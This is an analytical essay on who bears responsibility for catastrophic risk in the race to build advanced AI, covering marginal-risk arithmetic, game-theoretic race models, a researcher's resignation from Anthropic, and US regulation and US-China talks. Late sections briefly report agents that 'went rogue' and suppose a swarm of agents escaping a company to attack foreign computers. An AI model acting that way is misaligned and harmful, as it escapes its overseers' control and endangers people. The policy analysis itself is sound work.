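The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result into shares that add up to the whole. If the ten developers enter the race one at a time, and each answers for the risk it adds when it arrives, the first adds 20 points, the next 16, the next 12.8, and so on down to 2.7 for the last, which together make the full 89.3. Because no developer has a better claim than another to have come last, the method averages over every possible order of arrival, so each developer answers for 8.9 points.

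| Number of developers | Total risk | Risk each one adds | Charged to nobody | Equal split, per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| 2 | 36% | 16 | 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 8.2 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 2.7 | 62.4 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 0.3 | 93.1 | 4.9 |

A split like this would be a sensible way to share a bill, such as the cost of a fund for independent safety research. It would cover the whole cost and reward developers for taking care. If one of the ten developers reduced its chance of causing the catastrophe from 20% to 5%, its share would fall from 8.9 points to 2.2. Courts have their own rules for dividing a loss.

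If a developer left, the total would fall by 2.7 points, not by the 8.9 that the split assigns to it. Parfit gives an example of what goes wrong when people confuse their share of a total with the difference they make. A hundred miners are trapped underground, and it takes four people to work the lift that can save them. A fifth person is ready to help, and one of the first four could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If he credits himself with a quarter of the miners, he will stay, because 25 is more than ten. But the fifth person would have taken his place at the lift, so by staying he saves no additional miners and lets the other ten people die.

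An equal split can't make a risk acceptable either. A developer that has answered for its 8.9-point share is still running a 20% chance of catastrophe. That share also falls as rivals enter the race, though more slowly than the risk the developer adds. Anyone who thinks that rivals make no difference to responsibility should therefore reject the split as a measure of blame. Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. For example, two people who commit a murder together are each fully guilty of it.

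### The argument over AI companies

Some critics of AI companies reject the idea of marginal risk entirely. They compare a developer to a laboratory that experiments on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. Discovering that another laboratory is equally careless wouldn't make its own security good enough. The critics also point out that a developer can keep its added risk low by taking small steps. If ten companies each raise the risk by one point a month, each can call its own step minor, and next month's comparison starts from a baseline ten points higher.

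Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI developers with bridge engineers in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%, and even the low end is 10,000 times the engineers' limit. The 2.7 points that each developer adds in the invented example would be about 2,700 times the limit, so a company would far exceed it whether it reported its whole risk or only its marginal risk.

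Engineers can calculate their risks, but the figures for AI risk are mostly guesses. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and think it makes matters worse. A bigger problem with the comparison is that when an engineer refuses to build an unsafe bridge, people are safe because there is no bridge, but when a developer refuses to build an unsafe model, another developer may still build one.

Yudkowsky and Soares would not find that very persuasive, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter which company builds it first. If they are right, a careful developer is no safer than its rivals, and joining the race can't reduce the danger. They also doubt that fear of rivals explains why companies race, though they say the excuses don't matter in the end. AI researchers now say that China would otherwise build superintelligence first, but Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody gave this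 reason when OpenAI began. They think people who sincerely believed it would be horrible for either side to win would at least suggest an international treaty.

People who fear extinction from AI still disagree about Anthropic, and on AI safety forums the disagreement is often over whether to treat "don't build a doomsday machine" as a rule. Critics who treat it as a rule say that if several people are planning to murder a man, nobody else may murder him first by a method slightly more likely to fail. Anthropic's defenders answer that the man would normally live if nobody attacked him, whereas AI might kill everyone even if Anthropic closed. They compare Anthropic to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient likely to die without it. The critics reply that a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

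Consent seems to be the critics' best point. The people on the explosives truck's route would probably ask the careful driver to take the job. But the public has not asked Anthropic or anyone else to build superintelligence, and many people might say they would rather no one built it.

Some critics defend the rule by its consequences. They argue that people in a race are poor judges of their own case, and that a rule that exempts any company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals will restrain nobody. The defenders accept that a company would be reckless to continue if it could end the danger just by stopping, but they think no company is in that position.

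### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon extended the argument from companies to their employees when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed no rival would be as responsible, so they had to get there first.

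Coxon knew the replaceability argument well and rejected it. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him calling the decision to enter the race "a hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

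In an interview with Mills (2026) for *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some of the factual claims in the replaceability argument are weaker than they seem to people inside the company.

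Coxon considered moving to a safety role, but according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he felt that even this would be "complicit in the race". That view is close to Kutz's, and it is demanding because it implicates even people whose work is meant to reduce the danger. Kutz's theory might excuse some of them, depending on whether they intend to help the company win or only to make its models safer. Within a single company, it may be hard to make the models safer without also helping the company win.

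Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had a stake in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is a reason to believe he was sincere, but it has little bearing on whether his argument is right.

Two senior colleagues replied in public, and neither disputed the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another research leader, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Speaking for himself, he said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and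 fear of less responsible competitors, as Nolan reported.

Coxon and Hubinger agree on most of the facts. In The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, they disagree about whether fear of a less worried competitor is a good enough reason to keep working. Hubinger's openness is valuable to the public, but if each developer answers in full, that openness doesn't reduce his responsibility or Anthropic's.

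### Full blame and what to do next

Coxon's warning frustrated Forlini (2026), who wrote in Fortune that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, which was what people are supposed to do about it. In interviews, Coxon did float a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and on 5 October he told New York City Council that "we need some kind of slowdown" in developing frontier models, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. But governments, or all the companies together, would have to carry out these suggestions, which leaves open what one company should do while the others carry on.

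Forlini's complaint applies to the whole view. If every developer in the race is fully responsible, a developer choosing between two ways of staying in it learns only that it will be to blame either way. People can become careless when they will be to blame whatever they do. A supporter of the view can answer that each developer is responsible for its own risk, so one with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe has less to justify than one with a 20% chance. That gives a developer a reason to be careful, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should stay in the race.

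Leaving could also increase the total risk. Suppose nine of the ten developers in the invented example still have a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe, and the tenth has a 5% chance. The total risk is 87.2%. If the careful developer leaves and isn't replaced, the total falls to 86.6%. If a typical developer takes over its staff, customers and computers, the total rises to 89.3%. Leaving reduces the expected risk only if the chance of such a replacement is below one in four. The same reasoning applies to a careful researcher whose job goes to someone less careful.

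Kutz would say that this calculation doesn't remove the careful developer's accountability for what it helps to build, and he seems to be right. But being accountable for an act doesn't always make the act a mistake. The careful truck driver should probably take the job. If she falls asleep at the wheel, the people on the route can demand an explanation, and she can't reply that the usual driver was ten times more dangerous. Similarly, a developer may have a good reason to join the race if it is safer than its rivals, but it still owes the public a justification for all the risk it runs.

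## The view that competition leaves a developer no real choice

A developer that owes the public a justification for its risks may reply that it had no real alternative. If it had waited, a rival would have gone ahead and gained the rewards, and the danger would have been just as great. On this view, the danger comes from competition rather than the character of those competing, so a more cautious chief executive would face the same pressures and make the same decisions.

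A developer can admit that the race makes everyone worse off, itself included, and still claim that competition left it no real choice. Unlike the replaceability argument, this claim doesn't require the developer to defend the decision to go ahead.

Game theory can make this claim precise. It is the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Parties can get stuck in an equilibrium that they all dislike.

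*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, started this line of work with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Taking fewer precautions makes a team faster, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winning team was. The danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. More surprisingly, it also grows when the teams know more about one another's progress.

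### Why the size of the catastrophe might not matter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance scholar David Tan argues that even the prospect of a large catastrophe has no effect on when competitors in a race act. Most people would expect it to make them cautious, as the prospect of nuclear war did. Tan, who first circulated the argument in 2025, applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do.

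Two players are each able to deploy an AGI system. The prize for being first is worth V, and deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, the catastrophe costs each player D, whoever caused it. The player that deploys first, the leader, can expect

πV − (1 − π)D − I.

The follower gets no prize and pays no deployment cost, but the catastrophe would hit it just as hard. It can expect

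−(1 − π)D.

A player would rather lead than follow when the first amount is larger than the second. Since (1 − π)D appears in both, it cancels, and the player prefers to lead as soon as

V > I ÷ π.

D has dropped out, so the race begins at the same point however terrible the catastrophe would be. But if nobody deployed, both players would get zero. Measured against that, deploying is worth its risk to the leader only when

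V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

Tan calls the range between these two values of V the "suicide region". A player in this region deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The race begins when the prize reaches 12.5, but deploying is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 37.5. With a prize of 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20. Each player therefore tries to deploy first to reduce its expected loss, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. If each player would instead lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the race still begins at 12.5, but deploying is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 262.5.

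Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The damage from a nuclear war counts against striking but not against waiting, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. He concludes that even a serious AI accident would not slow the race by itself, since it would only persuade the players that a catastrophe would do more damage than they had thought.

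The risk of an accident might even speed up deployment. A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If it gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and the rival's 80%, with D at 100, the smallest prize for which it would race falls to zero. It would deploy for no reward, just to keep the rival from deploying. Tan cites Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as companies whose leaders have reasoned this way. Going first does reduce the risk if the player's belief is correct, but when two rivals each believe their own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

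### What changes if waiting lowers the risk

The cancellation requires the follower to face exactly the same chance of catastrophe as it would have created by leading. Tan states this assumption openly, but he also assumes that a system becomes safer the longer people spend on safety research before anyone deploys it. The two assumptions are in tension if one player's waiting delays the first deployment or makes the rival hurry less.

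Suppose that one side's waiting cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The follower now expects to lose 0.1D, so a player prefers to lead only when

0.8V − 0.2D − 10 > −0.1D, or V > (10 + 0.1D) ÷ 0.8.

The race now begins at 25 when D is 100 and at 137.5 when D is 1,000, so fear of the catastrophe again affects when the race begins. In general, if waiting reduces the probability of catastrophe by *d*, the race begins at (I + *d*D) ÷ π.

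| Chance of catastrophe if one side waits | Race begins, D = 100 | Race begins, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 19% | 13.75 | 25 |
| 10% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The gap closes completely only if waiting removes all the danger. But when the catastrophe is very large, even a small reduction matters. With D at 1,000, a reduction of one percentage point doubles the prize needed to start the race. Tan's result is therefore most fragile for human extinction, the case that worries people most.

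Under his own formula for safety research, cutting the risk from 20% to 10% takes about 43% more research time, or a little over two years for players that have already spent five. Cutting it to 19% takes about 3% more, or roughly two months. It isn't obvious that one developer's restraint could delay everyone by two years, but a delay of two months is easier to imagine.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give another reason to think that pace affects risk. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI systems before the next one replaces it, so they will have learned less about safety by the time they reach any given level of capability.

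The assumption can also be wrong in the other direction. If D is 1,000 and a developer thinks its system is one percentage point safer than its rival's, 81% against 80%, it would again deploy even with no prize. A one-point difference, too small for anyone to measure, can therefore double the prize needed to start the race or remove the need for a prize, depending on its direction.

The result also depends on whether the rival would deploy anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that if one player waits, the other will too, and nobody deploys. With D at 1,000, the race then begins at 37.5 instead of 12.5. Tan would answer that in the final stage of a race, each player has to treat the other's deployment as certain.

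### Sharing the prize and penalising the leader

A player that deploys only when the prize justifies its own risk will still deploy too early for everyone else, because it ignores the harm to its rival. Tan counts D for both players and finds that deployment is worthwhile for the two together only when the prize exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D) ÷ π, which is 62.5 in the first example, where D is 100.

One remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize, S. The leader's advantage then shrinks from V to (1 − 2S)V, and the race begins at

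I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π).

Giving the loser a small share does little to prevent a race. The race begins when D reaches 15.6 if the loser gets 10%, 25 if the loser gets 25%, and 62.5 if the loser gets 40%. When D is 1,000, the loser has to get about 49% to prevent the race. Two companies seem unlikely to agree to this, and the US and China even less likely.

Tan suggests a windfall clause, under which a developer promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies the same idea to races in which each participant can find it rational to cut safety spending. But the effect depends on who receives the money. If the winner gave 40% to the general public, winning would be worth less, but the loser would still get almost nothing, and the race would begin at only about 20.8.

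The other remedy is a penalty that falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out. If the leader must pay D on top of its own losses when its system proves unsafe, the race begins at 37.5. A penalty of 2D moves the start to 62.5. Ordinary liability law mostly acts after the harm, but nobody could collect after an extinction, so Tan wants the developer to set the money aside before it deploys. The developer would forfeit the money for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. He accepts that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller sums would still narrow the gap.

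These penalties need somebody with the power to impose them. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary alternative. A broker would help developers share computing power, data and discoveries, charge a fee that reflects the danger of speeding them up, and spend the money on making AI safer. As the systems became safer, a smaller prize would justify the risk of deploying them, until the gap closed.

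Kapelko calculates how far safety would have to improve to close the gap. If the winner takes everything, the gap never closes while any risk remains. If the loser gets 10%, it closes when the chance of catastrophe falls to 1.25% with D at 100, or 0.125% with D at 1,000. The broker would also speed up the developers it wanted to make safer. Kapelko accepts that the plan fails if too much of the safety research also makes AI more capable.

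### When mutual restraint is stable

In a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The first to succeed receives a payoff of *A* and the second receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*.

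Suppose A is 100, B is 20, *x* is 20% and *c* is 40. A country can then expect the following payoffs.

| | If its rival holds back | If its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 60 | −4 |
| It accelerates | 44 | 20 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or accelerates. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual restraint. This is a coordination game, in which the difficulty is reaching the better equilibrium together.

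Accelerating alone improves a country's prospects by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), which is 24 here. If *c* were less than 24, each country would do better to accelerate no matter what its rival did, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which no promise of restraint is stable unless something changes the payoffs.

Tan and RAND agree about the mathematics more than their conclusions suggest. In the right-hand column, the country loses 40 whatever it does, so the loss cancels out, just as D does in Tan's model. The loss doesn't cancel out in the left-hand column, because the country's own acceleration creates the danger. Tan acknowledges that RAND models the time before a race begins, whereas he assumes that the rival is already accelerating.

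In their RAND analysis, Abraham and colleagues also assume that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, an assumption they say future work could change. If a second accelerating country raised the expected harm from 40 to more than 64, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that had accelerated. Whether or not its rival accelerates, a country should hold back if its own acceleration would add more than 24 to the expected harm. Developers use the marginal risk of accelerating to justify continuing, but if that risk is large enough, it can also be a selfish reason to stop.

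By the figures in the table, a country should expect to do better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which is about companies, lists five conditions that make such cooperation easier. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in the table: large benefits from mutual restraint, great harm from mutual racing, small gains from cheating, and small losses from being cheated. If an agreement guaranteed a cheated country a payoff of 10 instead of −4, the country would need to be only about 38% confident that its rival would hold back.

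RAND's longer version of the game has many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival accelerates even once, but it must be able to detect the acceleration, so RAND emphasizes inspection. Tan thinks inspection would help early on, when it could reassure a leader that its rival was far behind. Near the end, however, learning that a rival was about to finish could make the other side rush out an unsafe system.

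### Why the models disagree about the number of competitors

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models a contest in which each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point it destroys everyone. Only the player with the loosest restrictions affects that risk, so any more careful player can loosen its own a little and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, and their recklessness depends on the player that most wants to win relative to its fear of the catastrophe.

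This result only partly supports the claim that character is irrelevant. The scruples of the more careful players make no difference, but how much the most reckless player wants to win affects everyone.

The economist Mattias Polborn also finds that two is the worst number of competitors. In his numerical example, the players' gain from winning is a tenth of their loss from a catastrophe. Under his formula, the chance of catastrophe depends on how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology.

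| Number of players | Chance of catastrophe if power helps moderately | Chance of catastrophe if power is close to decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would take no risk in this example because it has nobody to beat. Loosening the restrictions slightly may well decide who wins when there are two players, but is much less likely to when there are ten, and dying is just as bad for a player however many others die. These figures are the best the players can hope for, because it is always an equilibrium for all of them to abandon restrictions entirely.

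In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled companies that divide limited resources between speed, which makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. They found that when more companies share a fixed amount of industry resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

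Once enough companies are competing, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. Her argument is close to Tan's, except that it applies only when there are enough companies. The number of companies also affects what governments should do about computing power and other inputs. Giving each company more of these always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer.

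Polborn worked on both models, which give different results because they make different assumptions. In his 2025 model, every player has a product and there is no finishing line, so an extra competitor mainly makes it harder for anyone to win by being slightly more reckless. In the 2026 model, success depends on being first, so an extra competitor gives the others more reason to hurry.

In the 2025 model, the danger is also a single unknown threshold, so ten players with the same restrictions are no more likely to cross it than one. If each developer instead had its own separate chance of causing a catastrophe, the result could reverse, and having more competitors could be worse even if each was more careful. For example, two developers with a 6.7% chance each would create a total risk of 12.9%, while ten with 2.6% each would create 23.2%.

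Today's developers sell rival products side by side, which looks more like the 2025 model. But many believe that the first company to reach AGI will gain a lasting lead, and if they act on that belief, the 2026 model may describe them better. A careful company that joined the race therefore can't assume that its entry made the others either more or less cautious.

### Whether an equilibrium is an excuse

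An equilibrium shows what each party will do if it cares only about its own payoff. It doesn't show that anyone was unable to do otherwise. In Tan's example with a prize of 20, a player can still wait, but it then expects to lose 20 instead of 14. People often excuse someone who does wrong to escape death or serious injury, but they are less forgiving of someone who does it to protect their income.

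Suppose the only two pharmacies in a town sell addictive painkillers without checking prescriptions. If either started checking, it would lose a third of its customers to the other, and just as many people would become addicted. Few people would say that the pharmacists have no choice, even though each is doing the best he can for his business given what the other is doing.

A country may have a better excuse for racing than a company does. Tan describes coming second as a loss of sovereignty, although in his equations the follower's payoff is never below zero if the system is safe. If coming second to a hostile power would itself be a disaster, the pressure to race is stronger than he calculates, and a government might fairly plead self-defence. A company that comes second to another American company loses customers and investors. It can cite competition from China as a reason to stay ahead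 of Chinese developers, but not as a reason why American companies have to race one another.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that racing serves even a country's own interest. They start from the usual payoffs, in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They think these payoffs underrate the dangers of a race, which include nuclear war and the misuse of AI as well as loss of control, so they lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They doubt that winning would bring lasting dominance, because a rival could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres.

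With these changes, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. But a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is never worse and sometimes better. The argument therefore also needs the claim that a country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but if they are taken literally, holding back is better when it cuts the chance of the rival racing by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%.

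They do not say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that scenario unrealistic, and in 2025 they didn't think a race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. This evidence applies less to companies, several of whose leaders now say openly that they are racing.

A competitor in a race can be wrong about its rival. In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb worried that it might set off a reaction that would destroy all life, but they also feared that Germany would build one first. Polborn quotes the memoir of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who wrote that Hitler also disliked the possibility of such a reaction and suggested that this contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. Arthur Compton, one of the American project's leaders, would have stopped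 if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Polborn calls the precision of that figure "pure fantasy", but Compton evidently believed that he could stop, even in the middle of a war.

A developer also has options other than stopping or racing. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, and they may all end up better off. One company can achieve less alone if some competitors would treat its pause as an opportunity, as Anthropic's Karnofsky expects. But it can still support rules that bind everyone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may want such rules for selfish reasons, because the rules relieve the pressure to cut corners.

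Competition may excuse a developer for failing to stop alone, if stopping would have achieved nothing and the developer had seriously tried to get everyone to stop. A developer that lobbied against common rules, or refused inspections that its rivals would have accepted, can't use this excuse, because it helped create the situation that it says left it no choice. The excuse is weakest for the most reckless developer, since the others are partly responding to how badly it wants to win.

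## The view that responsibility lies with governments

This view holds that if no developer can safely slow down alone, somebody has to slow them all down together. Only a government has the power to do that, so the duty to prevent a catastrophe belongs to governments. A company that obeys the law and tells regulators the truth has done its part, even if the law turns out to be too weak.

If two competing pharmacies sell painkillers without checking prescriptions, a law that makes both of them check keeps either from losing customers to the other, and fewer people become addicted. AI companies seem to see themselves in a similar position. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. A government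 can give that assurance because it can inspect every company and punish any that cheat.

A government also has a better claim than a developer to decide how much risk the public should bear. Anthropic's critics point out that nobody asked it to build superintelligence, and a vote in an elected legislature is the closest thing to asking the public. Laws are also harder to withdraw than a company's promises, because repealing a law takes another vote. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause by publishing a new policy.

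Finally, a government could take responsibility for the total risk, which no single developer controls. When each of the ten developers in the earlier example counted only the risk it added, nobody took responsibility for most of the total. A regulator that wanted to keep the total below 1% could limit each of the ten to about 0.1% and refuse permission to any that exceeded it.

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks governments could defuse the race between AI companies. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, he said that the companies' chief executives want something to step in and defuse it, but generally don't believe anything can. He thinks they are mistaken, because the race couldn't continue at anything like its current pace without huge stocks of computer chips and the energy to run them.

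### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He admitted that frontier developers largely set their own rules for managing the risks, and said that democratically accountable standards should replace them. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that the call followed incidents in which some of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue.

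Lehane wants Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. The rules would apply only to the handful of well-funded companies with the most capable models. He also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, and says safety should take priority if a company can't meet the standard without slowing down.

OpenAI holds only a moderate version of the view. Lehane says no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone, and he promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. That autumn, other executives also said governments could play a crucial role, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but it was unclear how much oversight their companies would accept.

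### How the duty moves from one party to another

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that on visits to Washington they often met policymakers who thought AI companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry told them that regulation would fix the problem. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk grew.

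The Trump administration has mostly left safety to the companies. In September 2026, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that America was leading China (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Later that month he met technology executives at the White House, on terms that one article's standfirst summarized as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In November, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

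Some companies also point to China. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who wrote in August about the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

In the United States, federal and state governments disagree over who may regulate AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

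The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would place duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. As introduced in July 2026, it would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state action, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stronger state laws stand. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state laws in the preceding year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which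 was a statute.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Senator Elizabeth Warren told AP that Congress has "an obligation to pass laws to protect our nation". But the new majority hasn't settled who should write them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers. These politicians all want the power to act, unlike bystanders who avoid responsibility, but their dispute may still cause a long delay.

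### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document that asks for four layers of control:

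1. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and make sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

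This arrangement reflects Thompson's idea of appointing overseers in advance. If a signatory's model causes harm, investigators could ask what the auditor found and what the board committee did about it, which is more than most voluntary pledges offer.

But the Accord isn't a law, and it gives nobody the power to penalise a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", and it probably has no force beyond that. The Accord also doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different checks. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but didn't sign.

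The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the document allows that governments may later turn its measures into law. None of the four layers requires a company to delay a dangerous model, and each company's duties concern only its own systems.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American government cites China as a reason for restraint in regulating AI, so what the two governments can agree on matters. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). They then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

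In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. However, VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

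On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China's account of the meeting was also general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

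If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning through the incident channel might prevent China from treating it as an act of war. But neither government has publicly committed to limiting what its developers may build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported.

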